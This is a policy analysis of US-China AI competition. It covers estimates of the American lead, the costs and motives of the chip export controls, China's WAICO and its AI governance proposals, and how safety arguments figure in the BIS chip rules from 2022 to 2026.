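China might slow to half pace because controls deprive it of chips, or because a pause in America leaves its developers less to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would roughly double if Chinese developers could not follow American work so closely, which suggests that copying matters a good deal. If controls instead spur China to greater efforts, as in the last column, the eight-month lead would disappear in 32 months even if the Americans never paused.

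A longer lead also takes time to build. If controls halved China's pace while American companies continued at full speed, the gap would grow by half a month every month. Starting from eight months in May 2026, it would reach 18 months in January 2028 and 24 months in January 2029. Anthropic expects transformative AI, systems powerful enough to remake economies and militaries, to have arrived by 2028. On these assumptions, American companies would spend most of the time until then racing.

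With China at half pace, American companies could also drop to half pace immediately and stay eight months ahead for as long as the controls worked, though advocates of the lead seldom discuss this option. Companies can use each month gained from the controls to widen the lead or to be more cautious, but not both. In Anthropic's first scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, and American companies do not slow down. Four months after Anthropic published the scenario, Amodei asked for a slowdown.

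### Estimates of the gap

McGuire's figure of eight months matches the result of an American government test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It compared 35 models on 16 benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, and inferred each model's ability from the problems it solved. DeepSeek's model did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, however, the model appeared to match American models released only two months earlier. CAISI's figure is more believable because it committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public. A planner who relied on the two-month figure would allow a pause only a quarter as long as one who relied on CAISI's.

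Estimates from outside government are mostly a little lower. The research institute Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months. In late November 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch comparison of six to seven months and suggested that the gap might grow to nine. The lowest recent figure is Epoch's finding that the best models with downloadable weights, a category that Chinese developers lead, have been four months behind the best closed models since January 2026.

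Other measures make China look closer. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap at around 3%, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) cites a Stanford report that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage. But scores can bunch together near the top of a test even when one model is months behind another, and rankings change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest leading models at cyber tasks.

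Eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate, though it may be slightly high for most of 2026. McGuire forecasts a gap of 18 to 24 months but gives no calculation, and even 18 months is longer than the largest gap in Epoch's record.

Estimates of compute vary more because they measure different things. McGuire writes that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, produces 4% of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies have more compute than these figures suggest because they also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China. Anthropic quotes a study that projected a ratio of about 11 if Washington tightened its controls. The 80,000 Hours ratio is newer and already higher, although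 the two may not cover the same chips.

These numbers pose a difficulty for the argument that the United States should stay ahead. If 16 times as much compute gives it a lead of only about half a year, extra compute seems to add little to that lead. Anthropic answers that Chinese developers keep up through distillation, smuggled chips and foreign data centres, so the lead would grow if Washington closed these routes.

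A first test came in autumn 2026, when Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation and the Commerce Department restricted rented compute. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has allegedly delayed releases for lack of chips. The best Chinese model scored 47 on a widely used index, against 65 for the best American one. This fits Anthropic's prediction, but the index had recently changed its method and American models had improved sharply, so nobody can yet tell how much of the difference the restrictions caused.

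### Would companies use the time?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, lists seven assumptions in Anthropic's paper that he considers unfounded. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he questions whether a large American lead necessarily leads to safer outcomes, citing a mathematical model of an AI race by Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, when each team's capability is private information, adding teams makes the race more dangerous at low levels of capability but less dangerous at higher ones. This shows that less competition isn't automatically safer, but it doesn't refute Anthropic, because the model changes the number of teams and not the distance between them.

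A bigger difficulty is that American companies also compete with each other. When Kimi K3 ranked ninth, the models above it came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. If one of these companies held back a model for three months of extra testing, it would probably lose customers to another American company before a Chinese one. Chip controls don't reduce that pressure. Reducing it would take American regulation or an agreement among the companies, and Amodei later requested both.

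It is also unclear how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down. Several people in Washington told Qian that stricter controls would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down, but none had a clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead was far enough. Qian concludes from the policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". Fear of China could then become a permanent objection to regulating the speed of AI, whatever the benchmarks show. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has already used the gap in this way, saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Anthropic starts from a similar estimate and concludes that Washington should tighten controls, partly to leave room for caution.

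### What the controls could cost

Ding warns that controls may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and of supply chains that later controls could not reach. How much this matters depends on when AI transforms economies and armies. If that happens within two or three years, China has little time to build a replacement industry. If it takes a decade or more, as Ding expects because electricity and similar technologies spread slowly, the benefit of the controls fades while the damage lasts. He points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected such AI in 2026 or 2027, while Anthropic now says 2028. A weak point in Ding's own forecast is that he mentions but gives little weight to the possibility that AI that helps build better AI might spread much faster than electricity did.

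Anthropic replies that Beijing was subsidising chipmakers years before the controls, and that those chipmakers still lag far behind. It adds that developers need compute even to find more efficient methods, because they have to run experiments. Evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, as Ding would expect. But by Tom's Hardware's figures, Huawei's next accelerator has about one twenty-fifth of the peak speed of Nvidia's Rubin R200, so for now the move puts DeepSeek at a disadvantage and does little to shorten the American lead.

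The controls may also damage the cooperation with China that an American lead is supposed to make possible. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, complains that Anthropic does not explain how deeper engagement on safety would survive "sharper competitive denial". In a post quoted by Domino Theory, he says that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition will make technical dialogue harder. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby goes further and would consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact.

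One example of the damage comes from a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the US AI Action Plan appeared with an opening line about a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Chinese participant said that this language made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. This is only one remark, but it concerns the people Anthropic says it wants to work with. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to open an AI dialogue although most of the controls remained, which counts against Triolo's argument. The agreement shows that pressure and talks can coexist, but officials can meet without their scientists sharing anything useful.

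### Companies that gain from controls and from sales

Anthropic and other American companies that sell closed models stand to gain from restrictions on Chinese developers. When Bloomberg Businessweek had several models build the same website for a fictional coffee shop, Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99, Kimi K3 $11.91 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max $4.08, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). The founder of Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, said that a Chinese model had cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000, and that he would use Anthropic if cost were no problem. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that cheap, capable open models will turn AI models into a commodity, which would be disastrous for the profit margins of companies like Anthropic.

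The timing adds to the suspicion, since Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking valuations of about a trillion dollars in their stock market debuts. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) links Anthropic's appeal for government help against Chinese distillation to investors' doubts about how well the company can defend its market position.

Chip sellers have the opposite interest. Nvidia, which loses sales when Washington refuses a licence, has called the controls "misguided". Transformer reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also resisted stronger controls. Sacks defended sales on strategic grounds, arguing that the United States is better off if Chinese AI runs on American chips than if China has an incentive to build its own.

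Other companies profit from the idea of a race whatever the outcome of the chip dispute. Palantir and Scale AI warned of Chinese advances while seeking a larger Pentagon budget for AI, and both won large defence contracts. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The AI Now Institute's complaint about the race applies better to this campaign than to Anthropic.

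Transformer discloses that its primary funder also funded CSET and RAND, two research groups that appear to have influenced Biden's chip policy.

Amodei's company has a commercial interest in the argument for keeping a lead over China, and that interest has grown since DeepSeek's R1 showed in January 2025 that Chinese models could threaten American sales. But he had already proposed restricting rivals' access to chips in a 2024 essay, which is some evidence that he believes the argument.

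### How the argument looks from Beijing

The essay that is evidence of Amodei's sincerity also describes a strategy that the Chinese Communist Party would read as a plan to end its rule. As Transformer summarises it, a group of allied countries would build up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies in return for a share of AI's economic benefits, or face a superior military equipped with AI. Anthropic's 2028 paper lists safety alongside other benefits of a lead, including military deterrence, global sales of American AI and favourable terms with authoritarian states. Bessent said in Beijing that Washington would put "U.S. values" into AI practices and then "roll those out to the world".

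Chinese scholars already interpret Anthropic's safety commitments this way. The company does not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. A commentary from Fudan University describes these rules as the core of a "protective layer" around the company's work for the American military. A reader in China would also notice that the surveillance rule protects only Americans.

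A Chinese observer can learn little about American motives from chip controls, because a government that wanted only to win would impose them too. A government that feared AI would act differently only when it was time to use its lead, at some point accepting delays for its own companies. It could also say in advance how large a lead would be enough. Washington has not given a figure, and El Financiero reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration did not seem willing to slow down.

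## The Western case that China's AI governance proposals seek influence and protect censorship

Western critics say that China's AI governance proposals seek influence and that they protect censorship. These claims need to be judged separately, because a country can seek influence without exporting censorship. The evidence that the proposals seek influence is much stronger than the evidence that they protect censorship.

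### The Initiative and the Action Plan

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. A Western government could have proposed much of it. China called for AI to stay under human control, for testing based on how risky a system is, and for measures to keep AI away from terrorists. China also wanted the United Nations to discuss an international institution to govern AI, and wanted developing countries to have a stronger voice.

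Other clauses protect governments from foreign interference. In *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes one that asks states supplying AI abroad to "respect other countries' national sovereignty". China also opposed technological barriers and the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs and social order.

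In July 2025 China published the longer Global AI Governance Action Plan at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gives the full text, begins by calling AI a possible "international public good" that brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. Most of the plan's 13 points concern matters such as computing infrastructure, data, energy use and help for developing countries. The point on safety recommends risk assessments, stricter management of riskier systems, testing, and sharing information about threats. Like the Initiative, the plan is not binding, and it sets no level of danger at which a developer would have to stop. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on the day of the plan's release.

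### How WAICO works

AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* recounts that for a year no country publicly announced it would join. Then 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. The founders included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya. According to Fudan University, seven more countries signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia.

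Anna Sytnik's 2026 column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The intellectual majority"), sets out the terms of the agreement. Sytnik sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China. She writes that by 12 August the Chinese foreign minister had counted 38 founding states, though many had yet to ratify. None was a G7 or European Union country.

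Each member has one vote on WAICO's council. The council tries to reach consensus and, if it can't, decides by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 members vote, a proposal needs 26 votes to pass, so China has no veto. It would need 25 other countries to pass a proposal and 12 others to block one.

Other parts of WAICO's design favour China. The secretariat, which carries out the council's decisions, is in Shanghai, and the Chinese government is the official keeper of the treaty. Members must consider regional balance when they choose the council's chair and form the secretariat, but no rule requires the posts to rotate. Members pay annual contributions, and with the council's approval WAICO can also accept voluntary gifts from governments, companies and individuals or earn income from joint projects. Sytnik points out that the agreement doesn't limit any one donor's share, require a public register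 of receipts or include a procedure for conflicts of interest.

SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, lists three priorities for WAICO in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The first is training and joint research, so that developing countries can use AI. The second is matching countries that need AI systems with suppliers. The third is supporting the United Nations, including by carrying out the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

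Safety is among WAICO's general aims. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), members want AI to develop "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction". SESEC also lists mitigating risks and promoting secure, ethical and trustworthy AI. But none of the three priorities is about preventing harm, and the agreement covers only civilian uses. WAICO also has no permanent, independent body of technical experts, although it intends to help coordinate AI rules and standards. Its council can set up working groups, so it could create such a body later. Until it does, WAICO has nobody of its own to judge whether a member's frontier model is dangerous. Among members' developers, China's would have the most to lose from such a judgement.

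### Xi's speech of July 2026

The morning after the signing, Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time since it began in 2018. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that one of the four parts of his speech was about safety. He asked countries to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

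Elsewhere in the speech, Xi opposed what he called overstretching the concept of national security. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* takes this to refer mainly to American chip controls. He also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, cooperation centres with bodies such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and a Chinese weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules* (Xiong, 2026) quotes him as wanting to avoid a "new historical injustice" in AI.

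Xi gave up nothing by including the lines on human control, so they are weak evidence of how much he fears losing it. His remark about national security is more awkward for China. Within China, *anquan* (security) also covers ideology and information, so critics can fairly ask why a government that treats a chatbot's account of history as a security threat objects when another government treats chip shipments as one.

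Beijing would answer that every country may decide what threatens it within its own borders but should not hold back another country's development. That position is consistent, but an American official could defend export controls with the same principle of sovereignty, since a government may also decide what leaves its territory. The principle therefore doesn't settle the argument, and Beijing's version favours China on both chips and content.

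### The charge that China is building a bloc

An organisation like WAICO could increase Chinese influence without coercion. Suppose a country with few chips and few AI engineers sends officials to Shanghai for training. They learn on Chinese systems, and when their health ministry wants an AI system for its clinics, they choose a Chinese model that is free to download. A Chinese company provides the cloud servers and maintenance. After five years, the ministry's software, records and staff depend on these products, and switching suppliers would be expensive. The government then has a reason to side with China when countries discuss AI rules, whether or not Beijing asks it to.

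Technical standards, which are agreed specifications for things like how to test a medical model or store its data, can deepen the dependence. If a ministry writes a Chinese standard into its contracts, Chinese suppliers already comply and everyone else has to adapt. Sytnik calls WAICO a continuation of Beijing's long-standing effort to promote its own standards. China places experts in standards bodies, signs mutual recognition agreements, and puts its national requirements into contracts and aid programmes around the world. Sytnik is writing for readers in a country that helped found WAICO, but she still asks whether the organisation will give the developing world technological power or only extend China's influence. She advises Moscow to treat it as one option among several.

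European analysts have similar doubts. SESEC describes WAICO as the result of years of Chinese work towards an alternative to existing rules, compares it to the Belt and Road programme, and leaves open whether members will adopt standards led by China. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at MERICS, a German research institute on China, thinks the competition between American and Chinese AI may be decided in other countries.

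American officials are blunter. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. According to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, a US official told Reuters a year later that a country could hardly present itself as a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision. This complaint was about loyalty and supply chains, and had little to do with whether WAICO would make AI safer.

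### Di Dongsheng's plan for the developing world

Some Chinese scholars recommend the strategy that Western critics suspect China of pursuing. In September 2025, Di Dongsheng, deputy dean of the School of International Studies at Renmin University in Beijing, published an essay in one of the university's journals on how China could win the AI competition. The newsletter Sinification translated the essay.

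In *China's AI Strategy*, Di expects China to recover from its chip shortage and thinks data and cash flow will ultimately decide the contest. He argues that the country whose AI learns from and earns money from the more than six billion people outside China and the United States will improve faster. He therefore wants China to use "state subsidies, financial support, diplomatic pressure" to spread its AI, and to sell at a loss if necessary. He likens the free release of Chinese models to Mao Zedong's civil war strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the Communists built up strength in rural areas before attacking the centres of power.

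Di's argument is weak at one step, because a hospital that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers gives the Chinese developer neither data nor money. His plan works only if the free models lead customers to Chinese cloud services, cars, robots or medical devices, which generate data or revenue for Chinese companies. Critics who worry about influence should therefore pay more attention to these products and services than to download counts.

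Di has some access to government. According to Sinification, he has frequent exchanges with officials at the foreign ministry, the ministry for industry and information technology, and the National Development and Reform Commission, which does much of China's economic planning. But officials who meet a professor don't necessarily take his advice. In much of the essay he tries to persuade them, which would be unnecessary if his plan were already policy. Other passages are plainly his own views, such as his advice to investors to move into gold and his claim that Chinese people have an ethnic talent for algorithms. He also wrote after Li had proposed WAICO, so he can't have inspired it.

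The essay shows that a scholar with official contacts can advocate subsidised expansion in print, in language that no Chinese diplomat would use about WAICO. It overlaps with official policy on open models and on cheap AI for poorer countries, but it goes further than WAICO's agreement by including military systems in its list of exports. Di mentions the Global AI Governance Action Plan only in passing and does not present safety rules as a tool of the strategy. The essay is therefore good evidence that people near the Chinese government think about the developing world in competitive terms, but poor evidence that they invented the safety proposals to compete there.

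### Sovereignty and censorship

In a speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President J.D. Vance warned, without naming China, that hostile governments had used AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech. He said that countries which bought cheap technology from authoritarian regimes risked letting those regimes into their information infrastructure. The Action Plan and WAICO did not yet exist, so he was criticising Chinese technology more than Chinese diplomacy. He also said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and he criticised European rules on online content.

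The fuller version of the charge is that the clauses of the 2023 Initiative, taken together, let a government protect censorship without having to defend it. Suppose an American company offers a chatbot in a country whose government bans criticism of the president. If respect for sovereignty includes obeying local law, the company has to make the chatbot comply. If the company instead offers an uncensored version from abroad, the government could accuse it of using AI to manipulate public opinion and disturb the social order, both of which the Initiative opposes. If a foreign government complains about the censorship, the censoring government can accuse it of interfering in internal affairs.

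In July 2026 China raised the subject again at the United Nations, in a position paper on cyber governance. Stanciuc quotes its claim that countries "have the right to independently choose their paths" in developing digital technology. WAICO's members have also agreed to respect national sovereignty and the diversity of civilisations, according to SESEC. An international safety standard based on these principles could list "harm to social order" as a risk of AI and let each government define it, without mentioning the socialist values that appear in Chinese domestic standards.

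So far this is a prediction, since WAICO had published no such standard by September 2026. Sovereignty is also a founding principle of the United Nations, and democracies insist on it too. European governments expect American companies to obey European law, and they disliked Vance's criticism for much the same reason that Beijing dislikes criticism of its censorship. Kenya and Brazil can want control over the AI their citizens use without wanting to silence anyone. China censored the internet for decades before it had a global AI initiative, so sovereignty clauses hardly change what it can do at home. But they would help other governments justify copying Chinese content rules, because those governments could cite an international text that appears to approve of them.

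Chinese models can spread censorship more directly. American government testers reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models did. A ministry that builds a school tutor on such a model may unknowingly pass these narratives on to pupils. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that answers questions the original avoided. But retraining takes money and skilled people, which many of WAICO's members lack.

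### Seats, the United Nations and Pax Silica

China's defenders point out that most countries have had little say in AI governance. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven major international AI initiatives not run by the UN and found that 118 countries, most of them in the developing world, belonged to none. AI Central cites an academic study that compared WAICO with 15 existing bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put development at the centre of its work. A Zambian government that wants doctors to have AI tools may reasonably care more about access than about controlling frontier models, which no Zambian company is building.

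Xiong, who supports WAICO, exaggerates the exclusion. He contrasts WAICO with the Global Partnership on AI, a forum linked to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members he describes as wealthy economies. But Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belonged to the partnership before they helped found WAICO, and India did too. The gap in representation is real for most of the other members, and China did not create it. China can both serve these countries and gain influence by filling the gap.

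A second reply is that China works through the United Nations. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI skills, a few months after adopting an American resolution on safe AI that China co-sponsored. China and Zambia then formed a group of countries at UN headquarters to promote AI training. The group first met on 3 December 2024, according to the UN's *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2024). In September 2025, by contrast, Trump's science adviser told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

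WAICO complicates this reply because it is independent of the UN. Sytnik gives a practical reason for a separate organisation, which is that the UN can bring 193 states together to agree on principles but doesn't distribute chips, cloud capacity or rights to models. Critics can answer that a separate body also gives China a headquarters and a founder's role that it would not have had within the UN. Both explanations are plausible, and Guterres's attendance doesn't show which is right. Working through the UN is also consistent with seeking influence, because developing countries have most of the votes in the General Assembly and a government that wanted only their support would also go there.

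Washington is also building its own groupings, and in December 2025 it launched Pax Silica to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Pax Silica* that about two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, South Korea and Australia. Members share investment opportunities, and the framework encourages them to coordinate export controls. In June 2026, 35 governments signed a looser American statement on AI opportunity. The Trump administration also promotes exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, and Arcesati wonders whether that push might inadvertently help the Chinese competition it is meant to contain.

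In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories. Outlook Business' *China Or US?* quotes the letter's warning that membership of Pax Silica cannot coexist with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate cause was that Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals, joined Pax Silica in June and then helped found WAICO in July. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it. China's embassy in Washington replied that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances".

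Xiao writes that some people in Washington see WAICO as a response to Pax Silica. Li proposed WAICO five months before Pax Silica began, so it can't have originated as a response, but Pax Silica may help explain why China wanted so many signatures in the summer of 2026. The comparison doesn't clear China of seeking influence, because two governments can both be collecting allies, but it weakens any American complaint that competing for partners is improper in itself. Washington has so far demanded more exclusivity than Beijing. Sytnik finds nothing in WAICO's agreement that prevents a member from joining Pax Silica, while the American draft would make countries choose.

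WAICO's reception suggests that countries are not simply following Beijing. Only seven of the 11 BRICS members had signed by September 2026. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had not, and India and the Emirates had joined Pax Silica. In their Delhi declaration of 12 September, the BRICS leaders welcomed the World AI Conference but did not mention WAICO. Bangladesh preferred to be an observer. Sytnik thinks India, which also wants to speak for the developing world, might join if WAICO gave its members real influence over decisions.

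### How to tell influence from public service

WAICO's design is consistent with wanting to help poorer countries and with wanting their markets and support. A government with either aim would offer them training, equal votes and cheap technology, because generous terms also attract members. MAZU's flood warnings would save lives whatever Beijing hoped to gain by providing them. The two motives should lead to different conduct only when China's interests conflict with those of the members.

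Procurement will probably bring the first such conflicts. If a hospital asks WAICO for a system that reads X-rays, the secretariat could invite offers from Indian, French and Chinese companies and publish the prices and test results, or it could quietly pass the request to a company in Shenzhen. It would be evidence of influence-seeking if other suppliers had no chance to compete, or if the hospital could not take its data to another company later. A high share of Chinese contracts would prove little, since Chinese products are often the cheapest.

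Equal votes count for less when one member provides most of the budget. If China provided a hypothetical 80% of WAICO's money, the secretariat would hesitate to displease Beijing, however the council had voted. WAICO could reduce suspicion of Chinese influence by publishing its income and limiting any single donor's share. Both steps would be credible signals because they would reduce China's control.

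Beijing's compliance after losing a vote would be even better evidence. For example, the council could ask every member's developers to report serious AI incidents to a panel of independent experts. The duty would fall mainly on Chinese companies, because few members have developers of frontier models. If Beijing opposed the proposal, lost the vote and still complied, it would have put a safety rule ahead of its own convenience. If the secretariat never brought such a proposal to a vote, the members' equal votes would mean much less.

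The censorship charge depends largely on what WAICO's standards count as harm. A standard on cyberattacks, faulty medical advice or loss of control would help democracies and dictatorships alike. Listing criticism of a government among those harms would confirm the critics' fears, especially if members had to accept the whole list to receive training or technology.

China's treatment of members that disagree with it will also help show whether it is seeking influence. Outlook Business reports that Beijing has been considering limits on foreign access to some of its advanced models, which would let it deny access to those members. Kazakhstan may be the first test case, because it belongs to both organisations and has minerals that both powers want. If it took part in American export controls against China, the question would be whether China still admitted its officials to the training courses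 in Shanghai.

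## Whether safety arguments drove the US chip controls

AI safety could be connected with the American chip controls in three ways. Warnings about dangerous AI may have caused the controls. Supporters of the controls may have added the warnings after the rules already existed. Or Washington may have wanted a strategic lead over China and would have restricted chips regardless of safety arguments. The last two can both be true. BIS explains its rules when it publishes them, so Washington's stated reasons are well documented, and the sales Washington approved help show how much those reasons mattered.

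### A speech and the first rule, autumn 2022

Three weeks before the first broad controls, President Biden's national security adviser described the thinking behind them in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He said that the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies, but that this was no longer enough. In advanced logic and memory chips, which do the calculations and hold the data, he said "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He added that the restrictions on Russia earlier that year had shown that export controls could also "impose costs on adversaries". He spoke of AI as a source of discoveries, growth and military modernisation, and did not mention accidents or loss of control.

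The rule of 7 October 2022 gives narrower reasons. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous military systems, and design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also says that China used AI surveillance tools on its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". Under the rule, BIS would review most applications to sell the listed chips to China with a presumption of denial.

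The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricted the machines that make chips, because it considered China's ability to produce the most advanced chips domestically to be "contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". This reason is closer to Sullivan's aim than to stopping any particular weapon. In the BIS press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), senior Commerce official Thea Rozman Kendler likewise discussed China's military and surveillance before turning to the message that "U.S. technological leadership is about values as well as innovation".

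### Wider controls in 2023 and 2024

Nvidia responded to the first rule by making slightly weaker chips for China, and a year later BIS changed the limits to cover them. BIS now rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Under the 2023 rule, data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a licence, as do some weaker ones with high performance for their area.

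*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. Its introduction treats AI models themselves as a danger because they can improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems. BIS said China wanted these models for the goal of "surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies". A later BIS announcement described the targeted chips as "critical for military advantage".

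The 2023 rule also refers to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers. As BIS paraphrases the act, national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. Congress had therefore made leadership a purpose of export controls four years before the first broad chip rule.

In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and on more chipmaking equipment. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a client briefing by the American law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. This is the law firm's wording, not the government's, but Chinese critics would describe the aim in much the same way.

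### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week in office, let close allies buy AI chips almost freely, capped the total computing power most other countries could import, and kept China under a near-ban. BIS also put controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

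In its summary of the rule, the White House warned that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and aid mass surveillance. No other main chip measure came closer to safety advocates' argument about misuse. Earlier rules mostly addressed what the Chinese state would do with chips, but this one also covered model weights because of what a finished model could do for anyone who obtained it.

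When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it said the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with the dozens of countries it put in a second tier. Neither objection concerned whether the dangers cited to justify the rule were real.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the formal rescission in November 2026 also removed the control on model weights. A government afraid of dangerous models would have had more reason to keep this control than any other. Removing it had little immediate effect because BIS had never enforced it and companies have commercial reasons to guard their weights.

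### The H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the 2023 limits. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 2,370, just under the 2,400 limit. A second limit covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, but only if their performance density was 3.2 or more, and the H20's is about 2.9.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China after all, because buyers might use it in a Chinese supercomputer. Three months later the administration said it would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the reversal to a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. He also said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

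The H20 was no less useful in a supercomputer in July than in April, but what Washington could get from Beijing and Nvidia in return for allowing its sale had changed.

The H200 was a much larger concession, with nearly seven times the H20's TPP and more than three times the 2023 limit. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. He said the policy would protect national security, create American jobs and "keep America's lead in AI", the last of which Sullivan had given as a reason to withhold chips.

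BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026, replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips up to about the H200's level. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer must not use them for military purposes. For each product, the total computing power shipped to China may not exceed half of what American customers have bought. This volume limit directly protects the American lead. A rule motivated by fear of an uncontrollable model would more likely have limited how many chips one Chinese developer could combine, since that affects how powerful a model it can train.

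### The rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could apparently rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the 2023 rule restricted exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not specify whether this included selling that entity computing time. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips. BIS now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

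That is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes guidance that a provider of computing services was not exporting anything and so fell outside the rules. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the extra powers.

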